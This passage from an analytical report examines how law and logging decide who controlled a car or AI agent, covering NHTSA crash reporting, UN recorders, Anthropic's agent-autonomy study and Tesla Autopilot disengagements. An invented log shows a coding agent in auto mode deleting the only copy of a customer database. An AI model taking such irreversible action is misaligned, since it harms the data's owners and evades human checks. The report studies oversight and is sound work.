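The order is also easier to change than a regulation. NHTSA has amended it three times since 2021 without the formal rulemaking that a regulation requires, and the current version lasts for three years from April 2025. Companies can't change the definition themselves, but they can ask the agency to relax the reporting duties attached to it. According to Walters and Watkins, the industry sought the 2023 change that gave companies five days instead of one to report some less serious crashes. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, describes how NHTSA extended the five-day deadline to the most serious crashes in 2025 and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones. Neither amendment shortened the 30-second window.

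NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, under the reference number RIN 2127-AM63. The law firm Honigman reported in *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* that the agency intended to publish a proposal in November 2025. Sidley expected the proposal to largely repeat the order and perhaps require more reporting.

November passed without a proposal to codify the crash-reporting order. In a March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) listed changes to its plans for rules on lighting, windscreen wipers and gear selection in automated vehicles, but none to its plans for crash reporting. In May the agency was still "planning" the rule. On 26 June it proposed new brake standards and withdrew AV STEP, a proposed programme of voluntary federal oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous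 Vehicles* (2026). No proposal on crash reporting appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### Laws that name the driver

Even when a crash report leaves open who was driving, traffic law needs a legal driver, because somebody has to answer for running a red light. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) is a model law that American states can adopt to identify one. Under it, a company called the automated-driving provider declares to the state that it will be the legal driver of certain vehicles whenever they drive themselves. The provider might be the carmaker, the software developer, a fleet operator or even an insurer. An owner can't register an automated vehicle unless a provider has accepted responsibility for it, so every driverless car on the road should have a legal driver.

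The act defines when the provider is driving. Automated operation begins when the system performs the entire driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed and watching the road. It continues until a human driver or operator, other than the provider, ends it.

Software can therefore start automated operation but can't end it. If the system fails and nobody takes over, the provider is still the driver. This is sensible, since a company shouldn't be able to stop being the driver by having its system disengage. The test is less clear about what a person must do to end automated operation, because the definition doesn't specify how long or deliberate the takeover must be. A passenger who grabs the wheel in fright for half a second may have taken over the driving or only interfered with it.

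Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government authorises vehicles that can do this safely and legally, and a company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person who sits at the controls while a self-driving feature is engaged, but does not control the vehicle, is the "user-in-charge". This person cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding, but keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

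When the car needs help, it issues a transition demand, a signal that the user must take control within a set period. The car must keep driving safely during that period. The user's immunity ends when the period does, even if the user has done nothing. The Act doesn't set the same period for every car, so it can be longer where the feature allows more distraction.

The same crash can have opposite legal outcomes under the two laws. Suppose a car signals that its user must take over within ten seconds, but the user is asleep. After twelve seconds the car, still slowing down, hits a cyclist. Under the American model law, the provider is the driver because no human terminated automated operation. Under the UK Act, the user's immunity ended two seconds before the collision, and prosecutors could consider charging the user. The British rule therefore gives users a reason to stay awake, and the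 American rule gives companies a reason to build cars that can cope with a sleeping user.

Neither test has had much use. The American act has no force until a state enacts it, and no state appears to have done so. *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2021), from Alabama's transport policy research centre (ATPRC), analyses what adoption would involve there. The UK Act became law in May 2024, but the government's target for putting the whole scheme into effect was the second half of 2027. Courts may therefore not hear a case about the immunity for some time.

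Both laws also exclude driver assistance, so neither would have decided who was driving at Katy. The Uniform Law Commission left it out because the designers of these features expect a human to monitor the road. The UK Act does make it an offence to market such features in a way that is likely to make people think a car can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. But the Act leaves the driver responsible for the driving, however much of it the feature does. Most current disputes in which a company and a driver blame each other involve driver assistance.

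### The person or the algorithm

Financial regulators already require firms to distinguish human decisions from automated ones. Under EU rules that have applied since January 2018, investment firms must report their transactions by the end of the next working day. Each report identifies the person or computer algorithm within the firm that made the decision to buy or sell, and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. Every algorithm has its own identifying code.

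A trader might decide to buy 100,000 shares and leave it to an algorithm to split the order into small purchases over an afternoon. The firm would report the trader as responsible for the decision and the algorithm for the execution. This avoids the question of whether the trade as a whole was automated, which has no good answer. The same approach would suit a car in which a person controls the speed and software controls the steering.

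The rules are less strict when a person and an algorithm both take part in executing a trade. The firm must then report which of them had primary responsibility, using criteria it has set in advance. Because each firm chooses its own criteria, two firms with the same software and the same traders could report the same trade differently. Still, setting the criteria in advance prevents a firm from waiting to see whether a trade goes badly before deciding whether to attribute it to the person or the algorithm.

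### Whether any law does this for software agents

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and its preamble explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, a system that needs a person to type in all its inputs still has enough autonomy if it produces its output by itself. Only systems that work entirely through manual human involvement fail this part of the definition.

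Autonomy in this sense is a property of the product that helps determine whether the Act applies, so it doesn't change from minute to minute. Claude Code is the same AI system whether a person approves each command in Manual mode or it runs with bypassPermissions. The definition therefore doesn't help an investigator determine which mode was in use at a particular time.

The Act's rules on human oversight are closer to what the investigator needs. They apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that a person can disregard or reverse an output and can stop the system. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. They guarantee that somebody is able to intervene, but they don't establish who was in control when that person could have intervened and didn't.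 Compensation for any harm mostly falls under other laws, including the EU's product liability rules.

One provision does concern individual decisions. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is in effect a legally required approval prompt, and it shows that legislators can regulate single actions when they think the stakes are high enough.

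Guidance written specifically for agents leaves more decisions to the organisations that use them. Singapore's government published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends limiting what an agent can access and deciding beforehand which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. But each organisation decides where to put its checkpoints. Neither this framework nor the AI Act defines when an agent's autonomy switches on or off, and no regulator elsewhere appears to have done so.

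Someone could probably write a rule for agents. The trading rules suggest labeling every action as approved by a person, by another program or by nobody. This would be difficult when the approval and the action are far apart. An agent might write a script in the morning without asking anyone, and an engineer might run it in the afternoon without reading it. A label on the last action would name the engineer. NHTSA dealt with a similar problem by looking back 30 seconds, but an agent's mistake can sit in a file for weeks before it does any damage. It would make more sense for the rule to cover the whole chain of actions that led to the harm, though that is harder to put into a single sentence of law.

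### Ageing rules, loopholes and missing data

Critics can object that fixed definitions become outdated. NHTSA's order takes its driving levels from the April 2021 edition of SAE's standard, and a 2026 Utah law ties its definitions to the same edition. If SAE changes the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3, the legal boundary will stay the same until someone amends the law. A good reason to accept this is that an engineering committee that includes carmakers' employees could otherwise change the law by publishing a new edition.

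The problem is worse for software agents. Anthropic changed the starting mode of Claude Code within months, while NHTSA took about two years between its last two amendments, so a law that named "auto mode" might be out of date before it took effect. But a regulator can write rules without naming modes. The 30-second rule doesn't refer to buttons, pedals or any company's product, which helps explain why it has lasted since 2021 even though the features have changed a great deal. A rule about whether a person approved an action could last in the same way.

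Definitions also give companies an incentive to design around them. Under the table of reportable crashes, a company that can call its system Level 2 doesn't have to report minor crashes. A company whose feature only assists a human driver also never has to become the legal driver under the uniform act.

Careful drafting can block some of these routes. Like SAE's standard, NHTSA's order counts a prototype driverless car as an automated driving system even with a safety operator on board. The clause about rejected and aborted attempts prevents a company from leaving out a crash by arguing that its system never accepted control. But a company that describes its finished product as Level 2 is harder to catch.

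Courts can also close a loophole that the drafters missed. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. That is much stricter than New York's hiring rules are with employers who weigh a score alongside other factors. But the ruling came more than five years after the law began to apply, and many people were refused loans in the meantime.

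The most serious objection is about data, because a regulator can define "engaged" perfectly and still have no way of knowing whether a particular system was engaged. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's web page about the order, acknowledges that many Level 2 cars record little about whether the feature was on, and that some can't send what they record to the manufacturer. If the owner doesn't mention the feature either, the manufacturer may never learn that it has a crash to report.

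Suppose two carmakers each have 100 airbag crashes in a year with Level 2 engaged. One receives data from its cars within minutes and reports all 100. The other relies on customers to get in touch, hears about 20 and reports those. Both have obeyed the order, but the company with better data appears to have had five times as many crashes. A company must update its report when it receives new information, but it doesn't have to look for any. The order therefore doesn't reward a carmaker for recording more, and may even penalize it for doing so.

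The order relies heavily on companies' own classifications, even though it is supposed to take classification out of their hands. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies mistakenly classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and others did the reverse. NHTSA has been working with them to correct this. Its public charts leave out reports in which the company gave the type of automation as unknown, and companies can ask the agency to keep parts of their reports confidential.

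NHTSA replies that it compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and that it can open an investigation and demand more information. The penalties are large enough to discourage lying. Several commenters wanted independent verification as well, but NHTSA rejected this, partly because it would delay the reports, which are most useful while the evidence is fresh.

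The argument about delay is convincing for the first report, which has to arrive within days, but it isn't a reason against checking a sample of the reports six months later. Police officers and journalists can establish that a crash happened and who was hurt, but they usually can't tell whether a driver-assistance feature was on 20 seconds earlier. The order requires companies to update a report when they learn something materially new about "engagement status", and that information usually has to come from the car.

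## The case for letting runtime records decide

Many of the disputes described so far would be shorter if people could look up what the system had done. A log of Kiro's approval prompts would show whether an Amazon engineer approved the deletion, so nobody would have to argue from the tool's default settings. In the Katy crash, a record of the steering commands might show whether the software or the driver turned the wheel to the right. The system also makes these records before anyone knows there will be something to explain, which isn't true of a company's statement after an incident.

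Runtime records show what a system did, whatever its mode is called. For example, a log that listed every action and whether anyone had approved it would show an unapproved edit made in Claude Code's plan mode.

Records can also capture degrees of control, whereas a definition allows only a yes or a no. A car's log could show, several times a second, the pressure on the accelerator, the force of the driver's hands on the wheel and the steering angle that the software requested. People could then apply different definitions to the same crash. NHTSA could check whether automation was on in the 30 seconds before impact, and a jury could ask who was steering at impact. If NHTSA later decided that 30 seconds was too short, it could use the logs to recount old crashes, which it couldn't do with only a yes or a no for each one.

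All of this assumes that the system kept a log and that whoever holds it will hand it over.

### The recorder for automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already requires a recorder in every car with an automated lane keeping system. This system steers and controls the car's speed, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. While active, it performs the whole driving task, and it issues a transition demand when the driver has to take over. The recorder, called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, lets investigators work out how the system and the driver interacted.

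The recorder must log at least these events:

- the driver switching the system on
- the system switching off, and whether this was because the driver used the off control, steered, or pressed a pedal while holding the wheel
- each transition demand and the reason for it, such as a system failure or a driver who has unbuckled
- the system reducing or suppressing the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, which the car performs if, for example, the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand
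- severe failures of the system or the car
- a detected collision, and the signal that triggers the car's separate crash recorder
- lane changes, though the car has to keep some of these entries only if an emergency, a crash or an override follows within seconds

This list separates two kinds of accelerator press that people confused after the Katy crash. If the driver presses the pedal while holding the wheel and the system switches off, the recorder logs a deactivation. If the press instead triggers a request for the driver to take over, the recorder logs a transition demand, and the system is still on. The regulation defines an override as driver input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control "while the system is still active".

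Each entry has a date, a time to the second and a reason, and the time must be accurate to within one second. At 130 km/h a car travels 36 metres in a second, so the time stamps alone can't always show whether the driver took over before or after an obstacle came into view. When several entries have the same time stamp, the record must preserve their order. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version running at each event. This avoids the uncertainty that arises when a system's starting mode depends on its version, as Claude Code's does.

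The regulation doesn't set a fixed period for keeping the data. When the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the text gives 2,500 time stamps as a possible capacity, enough for about six months of use at roughly 14 entries a day. In Britain, manufacturers must state how long the recorder keeps its data and how to download it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

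If the car also has a standard crash recorder, investigators must be able to retrieve at least the last 30 seconds of entries before that recorder was triggered. If the driver switched on lane keeping 40 minutes before a crash and touched nothing afterward, those 30 seconds may contain no entries. The regulation therefore also requires access to the most recent activation or deactivation since the car was started, which in this case shows that the system was on.

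The recorder logs changes of control but doesn't have to store details of the driving, such as the steering angle or how far the driver pressed a pedal. An investigator therefore has to assume that each recorded state continued until the next entry. This is adequate for the recorder's purpose. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, the UN working party agreed that the main aim was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. People could also use the data to settle liability, but this was not the primary goal.

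A United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021. The United States is not one of them, and the regulation doesn't cover driver assistance, so it would not have required a recorder in the Katy car. The nearest American equivalent is a voluntary standard, SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which recommends a common data format for Levels 3 to 5 because a car without a human driver may hold the only record of its collision. The UN has also been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, and Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what its recorder should store.

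### Flight recorders and crash recorders

Airliners have carried much better recorders for decades. American rules require the recorders on airliners built since August 2002 to capture 88 kinds of data, including whether the autopilot is engaged, which modes the automatic flight controls and the autothrottle are in, what the pilots do with the controls, and how the control surfaces on the wings and tail move. The recorders keep at least the last 25 hours of data.

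After Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed in San Francisco in July 2013, killing three passengers, investigators could establish from the recorded mode data that nothing automatic was maintaining the aircraft's speed. The pilots had expected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to do this during the approach. But one of them had selected an unsuitable autopilot mode and then pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. In HOLD the autothrottle stays on but doesn't control speed. The aircraft slowed until it was too late to recover, and it hit a seawall short of the runway. A record of only "autothrottle on" would have supported the pilots' mistaken belief that it was controlling their speed.

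Ordinary American cars have event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash. Federal rules don't require the recorders, but they specify what data a car must record if it has one. The required data include the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position, whether the driver was braking, and when the airbags deployed. They don't include whether any automation was on, and steering wheel position is optional. The rules long required only five seconds of driving data before the crash, sampled twice a second. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted an amendment that lengthens this to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second, but didn't add automation to the required data.

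For a crash like the one in Katy, the required data could confirm that somebody had pressed the accelerator to the floor, but not show whether FSD was on or what was steering. Even the longer recording is shorter than NHTSA's 30-second reporting window. A manufacturer can store more than the rules require, but then it decides what to store.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Software agents are easier to record than cars, because every tool call already passes through a program that can log it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used such data to study how much people let agents do alone. The company used a tool meant to protect users' privacy to analyse millions of interactions. For Claude Code, it could follow sessions from start to finish. For agents that other companies had built on its models, it drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls but couldn't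 reliably group them into sessions.

Anthropic measured uninterrupted work in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to about 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

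New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic explains that people gradually stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong.

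That explanation is plausible, and if it's right, a session with full automatic approval may still have an attentive supervisor. But the two trends come from separate measurements, and the study doesn't report how often people interrupted the sessions in which they had turned approvals off. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who go on to use the tool 750 times may also have been more willing to trust it from the beginning.

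The agent often handed control back on its own. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A record that contained only the permission mode would show none of these handovers.

The study's limits are mostly about interpretation. A faster model finishes the same work in less time, so turns can get shorter without any change in how much the user supervises. The post also doesn't specify whether the clock stops while an approval prompt waits for an answer. If the clock keeps running, a 45-minute turn could include several human approvals, and it would be wrong to call the whole turn autonomous.

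For the other companies' agents, Anthropic had an AI model judge from the context whether a person was involved. The model found some sign of a person for 73% of tool calls. In manual checks, it was nearly always right when it found nobody, but it sometimes found a person who wasn't there, so the true share is probably lower. It could also miss a person who reviewed the work later, outside the data Anthropic receives.

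The figures cover one company's products between late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became Claude Code's default, so the share of sessions without routine approvals is probably much higher now. Anthropic didn't attempt a formal definition of autonomy, which it described as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" shaped by the model, the user and the product. SAE takes almost the opposite view, that a level belongs to the design. Anthropic still had to choose what to count, even though it had more complete records than an outside investigator is likely to get.

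### Inferring control from timing

Sometimes researchers have no access to the logs and have to work from what a system does in public. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became famous when agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. But people could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'.

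Many of the agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals to check the forum. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, and that an owner who stepped in would make its posting less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. A perfectly regular agent scores zero. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

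Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li also traced six viral topics to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The method left out 82% of agents because they had posted too little.

Judging autonomy by the timing of posts can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent posts ten times at four-hour intervals, except for one 48-hour gap while its computer is off. The mean gap is 8.9 hours and the standard deviation is about 13.8 hours. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a score of about 1.6, so the agent counts as human-influenced although nobody touched it. If its owner had instead dictated a post every four hours, the agent would count as autonomous.

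Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, so the main test was a 44-hour shutdown of the forum, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that irregular agents returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, and takes this as confirmation of the method. But elsewhere in the paper, Li says that regular agents returned before their owners could intervene, because they needed no manual reconnection, and takes that as confirmation too. The two sets of figures cover different periods and might both be right, but the explanations contradict each other, which leaves the method with little support.

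Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) interpret irregular timing in the opposite way in *Form Without Function*. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing. The researchers concluded that these 99 accounts were automated, because the accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. One had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These results don't directly conflict with Li's, since Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li excluded comments because agents may write them in reaction to others. Together, the results show that irregular timing can come from a person or from a script.

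*Autoreflection* (2026) similarly judged one prolific account to be automated because 48% of the gaps between its comments were shorter than five seconds. That conclusion seems safe, since nobody types that fast, but the speed shows only that a program submitted the comments. A person could have written the program and told it exactly what to post, in which case it would be odd to call the account autonomous.

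### One invented log and three rules

Better records would remove much of this guesswork, but they don't remove all of it. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to free up space on a server, and the program keeps this log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The engineer starts a session in Manual mode and gives the agent the task |
| 14:03 | The engineer approves a command that measures the size of each folder |
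| 14:05 | The engineer switches the session to auto mode |
| 14:09 | The agent lists three folders it intends to delete and continues working |
| 14:10 | The engineer types "keep the invoices", and the agent removes one folder from the list |
| 14:12 | The agent deletes the other two folders, one of which held the only copy of a customer database |
| 14:13 | The engineer switches back to Manual mode |
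| 14:16 | The engineer approves a search for backups, which finds none |

An investigator wants to know when the period of autonomy that included the deletion began and ended. The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mode setting: autonomy lasts as long as auto mode is on | 14:05 | 14:13 | 8 minutes |
| The last human approval: autonomy lasts from one approval to the next | 14:03 | 14:16 | 13 minutes |
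| The last human input that could have changed the outcome: autonomy lasts from that input until the harm is done | 14:10 | 14:12 | 2 minutes |

The deletion falls inside all three periods, but the agent's choice of folders at 14:09 falls inside only the first two. Under the third rule, that choice was not autonomous because the engineer could still correct the list, and did correct part of it a minute later. The rule matters a great deal if the engineer's employer wants to know who was responsible for choosing the database.

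Each rule also has an awkward result. The approval rule counts the two minutes before 14:05 as autonomous, although in Manual mode the agent would have had to ask before deleting anything. It also gives full weight to approvals that may have been reflexive, since Claude Code users approve about 93% of prompts. The mode rule is easy to apply but doesn't account for what people do within a mode. Suppose the engineer had written a rule that forced a prompt before any deletion, and had approved this deletion at 14:11. The session would still have been in auto mode, so the deletion would count as autonomous under the mode rule but as a human decision under the approval rule.

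The outcome rule seems closest to what people usually mean by control, but it is the hardest to apply. If the folder was called "customer-database", the engineer could have saved it with a few more words at 14:10. If it was called "tmp-old", the engineer had no reason to object, and an investigator might decide that the last real chance to change the outcome was at 14:05, when staying in Manual mode would have produced a prompt. Two investigators applying the same rule to the same log could therefore place that last chance five minutes apart.

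The log also doesn't record what the engineer noticed and let pass. An engineer who studied the list carefully and agreed with it would leave the same record as one who was away from the desk. The UN recorder deals with part of this problem, because the car monitors whether the driver is available and logs a transition demand if she isn't. A coding agent usually can't check whether anyone is looking at the screen.

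### Who writes the rule for reading the log

The main objection to letting records decide is that somebody must first choose a rule for interpreting them. If the developer chose it, the developer would have much the same power as if it classified the incident directly. A regulator could instead define the rule, but then the classification would depend on that definition, with the log as evidence. Somebody must also decide beforehand which events to record. If the program in the example had logged approvals and mode changes but not ordinary messages, nobody could have applied the outcome rule properly.

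Supporters of letting records decide can reply that a public standard could supply the rule before any incident happens. UN Regulation 157 shows that this can work. A committee decided in advance which events count as a deactivation and which as a transition demand, and every manufacturer has to record them in the same terms. But the committee's task was easy because the regulation covers a single feature that keeps a car in its lane, with one driver, one steering wheel and two pedals. AI agents can take many more kinds of action, and their controls change every few months.

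ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are working on standard 24970, which covers logging in AI systems of every kind. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), went to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). An undated project page from DIN, the German standards body, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, dates the standard 2026 but lists the German version as a final draft.

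A related European standard, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. Its British draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 28 May. The standard is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. As VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains, the Act's logging rules are most specific for systems that identify people remotely from their physical features. Those systems must log when each use starts and ends and who verified the result.

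The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, partly because the standards meant to support the AI Act were late. Only one of them, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The ISO draft defines a "control point" as any part of a system's interface where someone can apply control. A person or another outside agent engages control by taking over a set of these points and disengages by releasing them. These terms would suit the Katy crash, in which the driver took over the accelerator but may not have taken over the steering. They could also cause confusion, because NHTSA uses "engaged" for automation that is on, while in the ISO draft the human often does the engaging.

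The draft has no rule for deciding who was in control. Each company selects the events to log according to risk, whereas the UN regulation sets a fixed list. The company must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The required accuracy of the time stamps depends on the type of event and the system's purpose.

This flexibility is understandable in a standard that has to cover both medical software and coding agents. But if the final version keeps it, one company could log every user message while another logs only approvals, and both might comply. An investigator could apply all three rules to the first company's logs, but only the approval rule to the second's.

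## Switching off just before failure

Even when a log records exactly when a driving feature switched off, people can still disagree about whether the feature was involved in the crash. If a car steers itself towards a parked fire engine and the feature disengages half a second before impact, the feature was off when the car hit, but hardly anyone would accept that as a full account of who was driving. NHTSA ran into this problem when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, and people who accuse Tesla of switching Autopilot off to escape blame often cite one sentence from the agency about the last second before impact.

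### From parked fire engines to a recall

The investigation began with eleven crashes between January 2018 and July 2021, in which Teslas hit vehicles that had stopped at the scene of an earlier accident or another emergency. According to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Resumes Inquisition of Tesla Autopilot* (2021), most happened after dark, at scenes that emergency crews had marked with things like flashing lights and flares. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 13 August 2021 and sent questions to Tesla and twelve other manufacturers.

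By June 2022 the agency had added six crashes to its list and dropped one, in which the Tesla had hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on. The remaining 16 crashes injured 15 people and killed one. As NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) explains, the agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it normally decides whether to seek a recall. The analysis covered about 830,000 cars.

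By this time, the agency was focusing less on why Autopilot had failed to avoid the emergency vehicles than on why the drivers had failed to avoid them. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel before the impact, as Tesla required, and the cars had prompted only two of them to pay attention in the preceding five minutes. The drivers had apparently satisfied Tesla's checks without watching the road.

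The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for example because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of these frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In the other 256 crashes, the car left a slippery road, or left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer.

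On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and promised a software update with more effective warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024. It concluded in its closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), that Tesla had paired a weak system for keeping drivers attentive with a very permissive feature, and that this had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

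The same day, NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and the agency wanted to know why these weren't part of the recall. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

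Nearly 99% of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the update is good enough, which is the subject of NHTSA's inquiry. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have closed the inquiry or published a result.

### What NHTSA found about the last second

The trouble came from NHTSA's statement in the June 2022 document that, on average in the sixteen crashes, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact".

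Some news reports handled this carefully. Krisher (2022), in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*, kept the words "on average", and Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* quoted the sentence in full. But TweakTown's headline, *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash*, presented an average over sixteen crashes as how Tesla's cars behave in general. The article quoted the sentence correctly, though many people probably saw only the headline.

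The difference matters because very different sets of crashes can have the same average. If Autopilot switched off half a second before impact in fifteen crashes and seven seconds before in the sixteenth, the average would be about 0.9 seconds. The average would also be 0.9 seconds if Autopilot stayed on until impact in eight crashes and switched off 1.8 seconds before impact in the other eight. The headline would then be wrong about half of the crashes. NHTSA did not publish the sixteen individual times.

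Still, if the average covers all sixteen crashes, the gaps between disengagement and impact add up to less than 16 seconds. At most three of the gaps could have been as long as five seconds, and none could have reached 16. Even without the exact times, this shows that Autopilot was driving until shortly before impact in most of these crashes.

By then it was also too late for the driver to do much. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second. An alert driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs slightly more than 100 metres to stop, so he has to notice the obstacle about three and a half seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who gets control back 0.8 seconds before impact can't stop, though he might manage to swerve or slow down a little.

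The drivers still bear some responsibility, because they were supposed to be watching the road the whole time. Where video was available, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA later measured how long the hazard was visible in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. An attentive driver could usually have braked in time, whether Autopilot was on or off.

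### Why Autopilot let go

There are several possible explanations for the timing, and more than one could be true of the same crash.

Emergency braking could explain many of the cases. It intervened in about half of the sixteen crashes, usually after a collision warning that came just before impact. Tesla's current manual lists emergency braking among the events that end FSD. If it also ended Autopilot in these older cars, Autopilot would have switched off late because the car had detected the obstacle late and was trying to stop.

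A driver can also end Autopilot by braking. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, but that finding doesn't cover the last two seconds. In its later analysis, NHTSA could identify the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. The agency counted these two groups together, so the figure doesn't show how many drivers ended Autopilot themselves at the last moment. The word "aborted" suggests that the system switched itself off, but NHTSA didn't define the word.

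Autopilot may also have been designed to switch off when it could no longer handle the conditions, for instance because flares and cones had made the lane hard to follow. This explanation could hold even though Autopilot switched off only in the last second, when a person could have seen the scene for eight seconds. Software that fails to detect a fire engine from a distance is also unlikely to detect that it is about to fail, so the same weakness could cause both the crash and the late disengagement.

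Tesla has also been accused of switching the feature off on purpose. It would have a motive, but the strength of that motive depends on how courts assign responsibility. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, reports that carmakers hold the driver fully responsible even while an assistance feature is active, because the feature requires constant supervision. If courts accepted this, a carmaker would gain very little from switching the feature off before a crash. But Robertson thinks the carmakers are probably wrong about the law, and the Benavides jury, which put a third of the responsibility on Tesla, evidently didn't accept their argument in full. The more often juries divide responsibility, the more a company gains from being able to show that its feature was off.

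Switching Autopilot off in the last second would not hide its involvement very well, though. It didn't keep the sixteen crashes out of NHTSA's investigation or save Tesla from a recall. NHTSA also stated that a driver's misuse of a feature doesn't rule out a defect, so Tesla could not have escaped by showing that the driver was in control at the end. Switching it off might work better with the public, since a company can truthfully announce within hours that Autopilot was not engaged at impact, and few people will ask whether it was engaged just before.

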